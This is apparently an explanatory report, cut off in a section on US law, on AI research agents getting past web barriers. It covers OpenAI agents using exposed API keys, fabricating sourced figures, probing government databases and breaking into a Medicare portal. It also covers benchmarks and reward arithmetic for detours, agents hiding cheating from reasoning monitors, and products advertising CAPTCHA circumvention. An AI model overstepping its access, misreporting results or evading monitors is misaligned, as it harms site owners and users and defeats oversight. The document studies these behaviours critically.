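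Permission to give up may also help. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a research model had lost contact with its assigned target. When the instructions offered a command for ending the task without penalty after an environment failure, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering the loss. At a later point in the run, when it was already debating whether the internet it had found was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. A research agent that meets a CAPTCHA may also be unable to finish its task by acceptable means, although the obstacle in the experiment was a dead machine. It seems sensible to let the agent report this before it has spent an hour on the problem.

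When an agent hands a CAPTCHA to its user, a person solves it, as the test requires, and the agent resumes once the page has loaded. The CAPTCHA still largely limits the number of automated visits, because people will not solve puzzles for thousands of pages, but it does little for an owner who wants no agents at all, since the agent still reads the page. In the 2023 test, the agent also passed the CAPTCHA to a person, but he was a stranger who did not know he was helping an AI. Services such as 2Captcha sell the same labour in bulk.

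Other products try to solve the CAPTCHA and continue, such as Browser Use's cloud browser, which has a CAPTCHA-solving feature. An agent built on such a service passes bot checks because the service is designed to pass them, largely regardless of the model's skill or willingness.

*Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a setting that makes an agent's browser sign its requests cryptographically, so that a site can recognise it as a verified bot. This reduces CAPTCHAs only on sites that allow verified bots. AWS says a growing number of sites protected by Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Akamai allow them by default. Site owners can also set finer limits. In AWS's example, a vendor admits one financial company's agents at up to 100 requests a minute, forbids them to create accounts and blocks every other signed agent. A signed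 agent that a site chooses to admit has the site's permission, so it is not circumventing the CAPTCHA. If a site admits no bots, signing does not help the agent past the CAPTCHA, and its developer still has to choose whether it stops, asks the user or tries the puzzle.

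## What did research agents do in training when a source was closed?

Mythos 5 had been told to attack a machine when it ran into the CAPTCHAs. The agents that OpenAI began reporting on in September 2026 were instead looking up health spending, school statistics and earnings in a Californian county. Much of the information they needed was on public websites. When an ordinary request failed, some of them tried routes that neither OpenAI nor the site's owner had intended, and one broke into a government server.

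These agents were being trained or evaluated. In training, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, software grades the results, and the developer adjusts the model to make the behaviour that earned good grades more likely. An evaluation uses similar tasks to measure what the model can do. OpenAI gave many of these agents access to the live internet, so they visited the sites of real organisations that did not know about the training or evaluation.

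### OpenAI's review

OpenAI began searching the records of past runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 16 September it published six reports of unexpected behaviour and introduced a process for reporting more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 25 September it said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

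OpenAI notifies an organisation when an agent may have bypassed the organisation's security controls, made its site harder to use or harmed it in some other way, according to *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, Bloomberg). OpenAI says a notice does not always mean there was a security incident and may only concern a weakness the organisation could fix.

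OpenAI said that most of the activity reviewed so far involved "routine research tasks", such as opening public pages to answer questions. This describes the agents' assignments but not how they carried them out, and the agent that broke into the Australian server was also doing a routine research task.

Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* separates three kinds of conduct that headlines tended to lump together: reading public information in an unexpected way, using someone else's credential, and trying to exploit a security weakness. The cases below are ordered from mildest to most serious.

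### Public pages at the SEC

OpenAI's agents read publicly available information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. People familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that the sites were SEC.gov and Investor.gov. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to data or systems, and no sign of a compromise, according to an Associated Press report carried by Education Week.

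According to OpenAI's own evidence, there was no break-in, but this doesn't explain what was unexpected about the visits. It may have been how the agents made their requests. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), by a group working with the non-profit research lab Transluce, lists the SEC among many federal and state bodies whose sites agents had probed aggressively. The agents often used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes violated explicit usage policies. The group does not attribute all of this activity to OpenAI, and it found no case in its data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

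Reading public pages can still burden a site. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one researcher found agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Each request was harmless on its own and could have been made by a person, but the university had to serve all of them.

### Other people's keys

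The owners of many public databases ask developers to include an API key with each request. The key is a code issued to one developer that lets the owner see who is making the request, limit how much each developer takes, and cut off anyone who abuses the service. Developers sometimes leave their keys in code they publish online, where anyone can copy them.

An OpenAI agent used developer credentials it had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. The data was public, as Outlook India notes, so the agent exposed no secrets, but it made its requests under another person's identity. The Census Bureau could not tell from the credentials who was requesting the data, and any limit or penalty would have applied to the developer who had been careless with them. An AI browser that reads the Wall Street Journal through its user's subscription at least has the subscriber's consent.

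Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* summarises a similar case from OpenAI's reports of 16 September. A model working on a routine question about earnings in a Californian county found an exposed API key and used it without authorisation, but could not retrieve the figures. It then made some up and presented them as data from the source named in the question. It is unclear whether this is the Census case, because Financial Express does not name the database. Such an agent would have wronged its user as well as the key's owner, because the answer looked properly sourced.

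OpenAI discovered this incident on 25 May 2026, more than three weeks before the Australian break-in and more than six weeks before the Hugging Face one. Somebody at the company therefore knew by late May that a model would use a stranger's key to answer an ordinary question.

Independent researchers found the same behavior at a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. Nolan reports that Kenneth DeGraff traced agents that searched the web for exposed keys and used them to download public crime figures. At least one of the keys came from a little-known code-sharing page. The agents further exposed one user's key by writing it into a log that anyone could read. The researchers stressed that nobody had hacked a private FBI database and that almost anyone could have obtained a key. If an agent had reported that the database needed a key, its user would have lost a few minutes. The researchers believe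 the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions about them.

### A failed attempt at the Department of Education

On 17 June 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that publishes civil rights data about schools. One request was a crude attempt to make the database ignore its normal filters, and it failed. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents had sent a series of odd values, which might have been tests for a weakness or guesses at how the database numbers the states. Cable and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not see the agents' reasoning.

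Cable and colleagues could see the requests because the agents had sent them through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies. The copies also indicate what the agents were looking for, since nearly all the requests the researchers analysed in detail match one question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-research questions published by Google. It asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment in 2017–18. The numbers are in a public government database, so finding the answer takes some patience but doesn't require breaking in.

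The department told reporters that its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". OpenAI was still investigating the attempt in late September, according to the Associated Press, which cited the New York Times.

An earlier Transluce report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes three more failed attempts, on the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data service Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). Its records came from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address and reports what it finds there. In all three cases, the agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and began probing for weaknesses after normal requests failed. They sent only a few probes to each site.

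The same records contain a milder case from 6 March that shows the order of events more clearly. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics began with an ordinary request to the source. When that failed, it turned to an outside tool that extracts the text of web pages, and it built a more elaborate workaround only after that had failed too. It went to more trouble each time something failed, as one would expect if the workaround were a means of getting the data rather than a fixed rule the agent always followed.

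### The Medicare portal

Australia's case is the most serious of those described publicly, because the agent got in. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, also ran a separate portal where researchers could look up aggregated Medicare statistics. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent visited the portal while researching public spending on medicine.

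The Medicare web portal refused OpenAI's agent some of the information it asked for. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said the agent then chose to "scale the fence", and prime minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent found a weakness in the portal's public interface that let it run instructions on the server without an account or password.

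According to an OpenAI email to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it then read back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. Creating a test file would not help answer a question about medicine spending. A person who did it would probably be checking how much control they had over the machine.

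Services Australia's own testers confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline that evening. Its staff also searched their logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. But they had noticed nothing in June, so the account of what happened inside the server still depends heavily on OpenAI's records.

The Australian government called the impact low and the conduct unacceptable, and both descriptions seem fair. Albanese said the portal was "non-sensitive" and personal Medicare details appeared untouched, but he acknowledged that the agent had reached non-public files as well as public ones. Marles said Medicare itself had not been compromised. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, asked her officials to move the old portal's data to the government's newer, better-protected platform.

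OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from AIHW before it turned to the Medicare portal, according to documents that Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November. The documents cast doubt on Marles's statement that the agents' interactions with AIHW's site and two others appeared "entirely normal". Albanese had named the three as sites the agents might have interacted with. Transluce's records also show probing of AIHW, but they date it to 20–21 June, after the Medicare break-in, so there may have been more than one attempt. As far as anyone has shown, Marles was right that the agents obtained only public information, but that was because AIHW's security held.

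### Twelve weeks of silence

Albanese's government was angrier about the delay than about the lost data. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

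Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October by apologising. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, give regular updates, and increase monitoring while new models are in training. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend.

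By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon called the Medicare break-in "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

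Kwon's advice is sensible for an old server with a security flaw, since other people's agents may find the flaw next. But as a response to this incident, it means a statistics office must prepare for attacks from a company that was only trying to look up information. Kwon also said OpenAI would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents, which would address the delay more directly.

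### Whose agents were they?

OpenAI has acknowledged the Medicare, Census and SEC cases. Most of the other evidence comes from outsiders, who have to infer an agent's operator from its requests. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also admitted its agents used public wikis as message boards. That admission gave researchers confirmed OpenAI activity to compare with other traces.

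| Target of a failed attempt | Date in 2026 | Evidence linking it to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Appears in the same urlquery.net records; no direct link |
| Data USA | 28 May | Shares targets, tactics and timing with confirmed OpenAI agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics; Transluce does not attribute it with confidence |
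| US Department of Education | 17 June | Tags beginning with "oai" on some requests |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Shares targets, tactics and timing with confirmed OpenAI agents |

The tags in the Department of Education case suggest that OpenAI was the operator, but they don't prove it. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag, and 99.6% of those fit the question about school counsellors. But the tagged requests were only about 5% of the traffic Transluce counted, and any program can add such a tag. Google's question set is also public, so other companies could have been running the same question. Together with the confirmed activity on other sites that month, the evidence makes OpenAI the most likely operator.

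An outsider may have little evidence to work with, as the Canadian case shows. Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to the archive's search service, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them contained an attempted attack, and nothing in the requests identified who sent them.

Trying to get past access controls is probably not unique to OpenAI's models, although they account for most of the confirmed cases among research agents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's post of 14 October about public benchmark runs in which MiniMax models, GLM models and xAI's Grok 4.5 tried to get past registration and bot checks, including at the EPA, the US environmental regulator. The post does not establish that any of them succeeded. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

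### How many ordinary runs lie behind these cases?

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often its agents behave like this. The review that found the Medicare incident covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the tabled documents. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models for much of the reading. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, but each may have received anywhere from one strange request to a hundred thousand.

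Even rare behaviour produces many incidents at this scale. If one run in a million ended in an attempted break-in, a billion runs would produce a thousand attempts. The dozen alarming cases could therefore come from agents that almost always stop when refused access. The rate could also be much higher, because OpenAI is reviewing the most severe cases first and expects to need months more.

Outsiders can't work out the missing rate from the traces they find, either. Transluce saw only the agents that sent their requests through a public archive or scanning service. An agent that contacted a site directly would appear only in that site's logs and OpenAI's, and an agent that gave up after the first refusal would leave almost no trace. Even the number of runs behind a single case is uncertain. Sayyid and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude made 10 to 40 fetches per question. At that rate,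 the 200,000 requests to the Department of Education would amount to 5,000 to 20,000 attempts at the question. But a few agents could have sent that many requests by working systematically through the database's code numbers, as some of these agents did.

### How training differs from a released product

The Medicare agent was an internal one that ran on an unreleased model, without the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on its public models. It had no user waiting who could have told it that an older figure would do. Metz and colleagues note that the companies behind such agents largely did not know in real time what the agents were doing. A person who asks ChatGPT about medicine spending gets a different model in a more restrictive harness. OpenAI's public fetcher sent one request to Chen and colleagues' test server and stopped when the server refused it.

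That comparison offers limited reassurance, because the fetcher stops whether or not the model would have continued. Training also shapes a model's habits, and a grader that checks only the final answer may reward getting around a block. Cable and colleagues see possible evidence of this in the urlquery.net records. In November 2025 the agents that may have been OpenAI's were apparently just looking things up. By March they were finding ways around limits on their access, and by May and June some were probing for security weaknesses. The researchers call this consistent with learning over one or more training runs, but not proof of it. They are less sure that the November activity came from the same agents, and a change of model or tasks after November would look much the same in the records.

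OpenAI could test the idea by asking successive versions of one model the same question about a closed source and counting how often each version bypasses the refusal. Its review now goes back to November 2025, so the company may already have the necessary records.

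## How can one tell the model's own planning from the product's design?

A server log can show that an agent got around a refusal, but not whether the model chose the workaround or a programmer built it in. Anyone who wants to stop the workarounds needs to know which, because the fix is either to change the model's training or instructions or to edit the product's code.

### Two explanations and their mixtures

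A detour is the model's own planning if it depends on what the model decided after learning of the barrier. In that case, the detour would not have happened if the model had written "I could not open this page" instead. The detour is product design if it would have happened whatever the model wrote at that point, because the harness, a rented browser or a company policy produced it.

Many detours will come from both the product's design and the model's planning. A company can give its agent a browser that solves CAPTCHAs and let the model decide when to use it, so the detour depends on both decisions. Training makes the two harder to separate, because the company chooses what to reward and the rewards shape what the model later decides. Under the definition above, a detour that the model chooses because of its training is still the model's planning, although the company is responsible for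 the training.

The user's instructions can also lead an agent to bypass an access barrier. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) separates this cause from the agent's own choice by giving each scenario two prompts and keeping everything else the same. One prompt orders the agent to achieve a particular result, and the other only mentions that a lot depends on that result. An agent that breaks a rule under the second prompt has chosen to do so without an order. For a research agent, the two prompts might be "get me the full text of this article" and "what does this article argue?"

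Four tests help to separate the model's planning from the product's design:

| Test | Result that suggests planning | Result that suggests design |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's recorded reasoning | The model describes the barrier and a way past it | The model never learned of the barrier |
| Change the task or the obstacle | The detour changes too | The same sequence follows every refusal |
| Swap the model or the harness | The detour follows the model | The detour follows the harness |
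| Tell the model to respect the barrier | The detour stops | The detour continues |

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer can record it. If a model writes that a page returned a 403 error and that it will look for a stored copy, and then requests one, the model probably chose that step itself.

A developer can also compare the page requests in the model's output with the requests that left the harness. If the output contains one request for a page but two went out, the harness or a service behind it added the second. This comparison is quick and hard to misread, but outsiders can rarely make it because the company holds the records.

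The recorded reasoning may leave out what caused the action. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research showing that a model's reasoning can look honest while omitting key factors, and that some model families' reasoning is much easier to monitor than others'. So a detour's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that the harness caused it.

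The reasons a model does give can be misleading too. Anthropic at first accepted its models' statements that they had believed they were attacking a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It then used a stronger method, restarting a run from a chosen point, editing the evidence the model saw and checking whether its actions changed. One model went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked authorisation. A developer could do the same with a blocked page by replacing the refusal with a notice of a temporary fault. If the model acted the same way, it was probably not responding to the owner's refusal.

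### Changing the task

A rule in a harness responds only to the conditions its programmer wrote into it. According to its documentation, Firecrawl, a service that fetches web pages for developers, retries a page once through different intermediary servers if the site returns the code 401, 403 or 429. It does not retry after a 404, the code for a missing page, because another route would not change the result. The topic and urgency of the user's request do not affect whether Firecrawl retries.

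A model that plans can weigh a rule against its task before acting. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning and had a hard rule against flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and checked for alternatives. Only then did it reason that the strict policy led to failure and that it should book a flight "as an exception". *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a similar case with little pressure, in which the agent noticed the conflict, kept to the rule and refused. Both cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often agents behave this way, and few web barriers are as explicit as a rule in the agent's own instructions.

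*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that suggests a sharper version of the test. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. To apply this to a research agent, a tester could put the council's vote on a page that the agent has already opened. If the model had been getting past the newspaper's paywall to learn the vote, it should now stop trying to do so. A harness that retries every refusal would still retry whenever the model asked for a blocked page.

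The main weakness of this test is that a harness can appear to adapt, since it may use different fallbacks for different sites and count its failures. A model may also repeat a habit as reliably as a program if it learned that habit over a huge number of training tasks. The test is most informative when the behaviour changes with something the harness's rules could not have detected, such as the urgency of the request.

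### Swapping the model or the harness

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHeal*, ran the most direct version of the swap. They built a sandbox of invented websites and wrote 225 requests, each of which sent the agent to a particular page. Every request came in three versions:

- The page was open.
- The page was blocked, but the agent could legitimately find a copy or another version elsewhere.
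- The page was blocked, and the agent could find at most misleading look-alikes.

The researchers also recorded 180 barriers on real websites, including paywalls, CAPTCHAs, login pages and robots.txt rules, and replayed them to the agents. In the main experiment, they did not tell the agents what they considered off limits. They counted a violation if an agent did anything prohibited, such as solving a human-verification test, reading text hidden behind a paywall or giving a false identity.

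Liu and colleagues ran thirteen models in the same simple harness. In the sandbox, violation rates ranged from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 28.7% for MiniMax 3.1 Flash. On the replayed websites, the lowest rate was 6.9%, for Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, and the highest was 42.1%, again for MiniMax. They then moved one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the simple harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming agents. Its violation rate in the sandbox barely changed, from 11.0% to 11.4%.

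In this experiment, the rate depended heavily on the model and hardly at all on the harness, which shows that a general-purpose harness need not change a model's behavior much. But the researchers had replaced Claude Code's own web tools with theirs, so any automatic fallback in the original tools could not have affected the result. The comparison therefore doesn't test what happens when a company builds a way around access blocks into the harness.

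A violation did not always show planning, because an agent also committed one if it opened a disallowed page without ever checking robots.txt. The number of steps the agents took is better evidence. They typically needed three to five steps when the page was open and between 7 and 26 when it was blocked but recoverable. Most took even more when no legitimate source existed, and DeepSeek's average exceeded 37. The harness, the request and the barrier were the same in the last two conditions, so the extra steps came from models that kept looking.

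A model can evidently become good at finding other sources without breaking more rules. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 raised the share of blocked pages whose content the agent recovered legitimately from 11.1% to 45.8%, but also raised violations from 7.3% to 13.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol recovered slightly more, 48.7%, with violations at 7.1%.

When both the model and the harness contribute, a developer would have to swap both to separate their effects. Suppose an agent gets past 40% of blocks, but only 10% after the developer removes the harness's fallback. The fallback accounts for 30 percentage points with that model, but another model might stop before triggering it, or might get past the blocks without it. Outsiders usually cannot run this experiment on a commercial product, because they cannot replace its parts one at a time.

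### Telling the model to stop

Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek an explicit access policy with a checklist for its final report. Violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. When no legitimate source existed, the model honestly reported this 82.7% of the time, up from 68.4%. These instructions alone removed about a quarter of the violations, so the model had some control over them. But the rest continued even though the harness had no built-in detour, so a detour that persists despite an instruction is not necessarily part of the product's design. The model may have misread the policy, forgotten it or disregarded it.

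*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) varied the instruction much more widely. It asked six agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping in their terms of service, their robots.txt file or both. An agent counted as complying if it opened no page of ordinary content.

| Model | Only told to scrape | Given links to the site's rules | Given the full rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
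|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

The agents often read the rules without following them. When given links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, yet it complied on only 14.2% of sites. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, and the agents had given a reason for 535 of them. In about 70% of those, the agent had concluded that robots.txt allowed access and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. On 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, only the terms prohibited scraping, so an agent that stopped at robots.txt would have found no prohibition.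 Many of these agents seem to have misunderstood the rules rather than planned to break them.

The user had also ordered the scraping, so the experiment measures whether a model will refuse an order more than whether it will choose a workaround. It also shows a flaw in the swap test, since models can behave alike for reasons other than their shared harness. Five very different models behaved almost identically when simply told to scrape, although their harness contained no rule for getting past access barriers. The order itself was probably the common cause.

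When told to ignore the rules, Claude still complied with 99.7% of sites' prohibitions on scraping, but it also refused 98.5% of requests for sites that allowed it. It was apparently reacting to the phrase "ignore the terms" without considering whether the site had prohibited anything. A fair test therefore has to include open pages, which a model that respects barriers should still read. People were not especially good at distinguishing the two kinds of site either. Under the plain instruction, volunteers declined to scrape 48.9% of the sites that prohibited it and 38.9% of those that did not.

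### How training can produce persistence

A model can learn in training to get around barriers without anybody asking it to. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a report that the source is closed scores 0. Suppose also that a workaround succeeds 30% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.05 for the extra steps. The expected reward is 0.3 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.25 for trying the workaround and 0 for stopping, so training will favour the workaround.

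A penalty can reverse this if its expected value exceeds 0.25. If the developer detects only 10% of detours, the penalty for each detected detour has to exceed 2.5, or two and a half times the reward for a correct answer. The other remedy is to reward honest reports of failure. If such a report earns 0.3, stopping has a higher expected reward than the detour even when nobody is checking, provided that an agent that tries the detour and fails gets no credit for reporting honestly afterwards.

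| Grading rule | Value of stopping | Value of trying the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report earns 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Honest report earns 0, with a penalty of 2.5 and a 10% chance of detection | 0 | 0.25 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0 |
| Honest report earns 0.3, but not after a failed detour | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Honest report earns 0.3, even after a failed detour | 0.3 | 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.46 |

The proviso matters because, as the last row shows, an agent that can try the detour first and still get 0.3 if it fails does better by trying. The developer has to notice failed detours to withhold that credit, so rewarding honesty still requires monitoring. The developer also has to know which sources were really closed. Otherwise, an agent with a 20% chance of answering a hard question from an open page would score higher by claiming that the page was closed.

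As models improve, grading has to reward honest reports more. If the detour's success rate rises to 60%, its value rises to 0.55, and an honest report worth 0.3 no longer makes stopping the better choice. A larger budget of attempts has a similar effect. At a 30% success rate, an agent that can repeat the detour until it works needs 3.3 tries on average. Those tries subtract about 0.17 from the reward, so persisting is worth about 0.83. This assumes that each try has the same independent chance of success, which may not be true on a real website. The model doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because training makes the behaviour with the higher reward more common.

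Some evaluations give agents no credit for stopping at a CAPTCHA. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that the evaluations of two web agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, counted a CAPTCHA as an ordinary task failure, and that other evaluations did not report such cases. It calls expecting agents to bypass CAPTCHAs "both unrealistic and ethically problematic". A score used only for measurement does not harm the model, but a developer who trained on the same score would be doing what the first row of the table describes.

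A model could learn to get around website restrictions from training tasks that involve no restricted websites. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists several ways in which training can lead to unwanted behaviour. The simplest is that the tasks reward the behaviour itself. A model may also generalise from milder misconduct, or from harmless tasks that reward long-term planning. For example, a research agent rewarded for persisting with difficult programming problems might persist in the same way at a paywall. Anthropic found and fixed numerous faulty training tasks before using them, but acknowledges that it missed others.

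A model can also avoid penalties by becoming harder to catch. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning for cheating. Under too much pressure, the agent learned to cheat without revealing its intent in its reasoning. If detection fell from 10% to 2%, a penalty of 2.5 would lower the agent's reward by only 0.05 on average, and the detour would again be worthwhile. The company would also have made the recorded reasoning unreliable as evidence.

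### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they ran into the limits of their working environment. This model "often kept trying", and on one task it spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access. In another case, it stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was working around a security check.

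This resembles the swap test, because a newer model persisted where older ones stopped. OpenAI does not say whether the older models had the same harness and as much time, so some of the difference may come from longer runs. The model's stated intention to get around the check is stronger evidence of planning, at least in that case. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

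Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the model's goals were "trumping instructions" and doubted that it had simply forgotten its restrictions. Reminding the model of the restrictions just before it acts could help to separate these explanations, since a reminder should work if the model had forgotten them but have much less effect if its goals outweigh them. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment.

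Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview "can sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success", and that Claude Opus 4.6 could too. Anthropic still called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release to date. During training, monitoring had caught the model expanding its access within its working environment when something blocked it. Anthropic saw no clear case of deceptive or very surprising action that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task.

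Both companies have reason to play down such behaviour, so their admissions are more believable. But the admissions mostly concern software work inside the companies, and neither company gives a rate that would apply to paywalls or robots.txt. They do show that recent models can plan their own way around an obstacle, so an agent that gets around a block on the web was not necessarily designed to do so.

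### Bot-check handling as a product feature

The evidence for design is plainer because companies advertise it. Firecrawl retries by default when a site refuses a request, and according to its documentation, developers don't need to handle this in their own code. Because the retry happens within the original request, a model that requests a page through Firecrawl may receive it with no sign that the site refused the first attempt. Products can also combine several fallbacks. HanzoBot, an agent whose documentation has a section on "bot circumvention", tries its own text extractor before Firecrawl and leaves Firecrawl's automatic mode on.

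Companies that rent browsers to agent developers sell similar features:

- Bright Data's *Browser Infrastructure for AI Agents* advertises remote browsers that "never get blocked" and lists CAPTCHA solving among their features.
- Kernel describes anti-detection as "the platform default".
- Browserbase offers CAPTCHA solving alongside cryptographic signatures that identify an agent to participating websites.

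These pages show that developers can buy features meant to get past bot checks and that some services turn them on by default, but not that the features work as advertised or that any particular research agent uses them. Whether a feature counts as design also depends on whether it runs automatically or only when the model calls it.

Developers can also design a product to obey access limits. *PatchScout* (2026) describes a research program that searches the web for material on a theme. It respects robots.txt where the file is available, does not retry a request after a 403 or 429 code, and does not bypass paywalls. The retrieval software enforces these limits, and nothing on a web page can change them. Firecrawl and PatchScout respond to a 403 code in opposite ways, but in both cases a person chose the response before any model saw the page.

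### Is every step instrumental?

One objection is that calling a step instrumental cannot explain why an agent took that step rather than another, because every step toward an answer is instrumental. Writing a search query, opening a result and getting around a block are all means to the answer.

The idea comes from work on AI risk. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in the following years argued that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It needs beans and an espresso machine, and it has to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. By their definition, the robot intends all of these steps, and the definition does not single out resisting shutdown as worse than the others.

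The objection is right about the word "instrumental" on its own. The test here is whether the model had received information about a limit, recognised it, and chose to get past it even though it could have done something acceptable instead, such as reporting that the page was closed. An ordinary search query doesn't meet this test.

Recognition matters because intentions depend on what an agent believes. In another of their examples, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, a model that misreads a site's terms as permission has broken the rule without choosing to. The model also hasn't chosen to break the rule if Firecrawl retried the page before the model learned of the refusal.

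A developer can check whether the refusal appeared in the text the model received, and whether the model behaves differently when the refusal is missing or more explicit. If it does, the refusal affected its choice. These tests do not require deciding whether a language model can recognise or believe anything.

If a model chose a detour to get an answer, the detour should become rarer when the answer is available elsewhere or when training rewards an honest report of failure. A fallback coded to run after every 403 error would continue despite either change until somebody edits the code.

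## Is getting past these barriers illegal?

A site's owner may want to sue over a way around a barrier whether a model planned it or a programmer coded it. The main US cases rely on laws against breaking into computers and circumventing copy protection, along with copyright and contract law, all of which predate research agents. Whether getting past a barrier is illegal depends on the barrier, and most of the rulings are provisional. In several cases, a judge has decided only whether a claim could succeed if everything the plaintiff alleges were true.

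### Unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue if it has lost at least $5,000.

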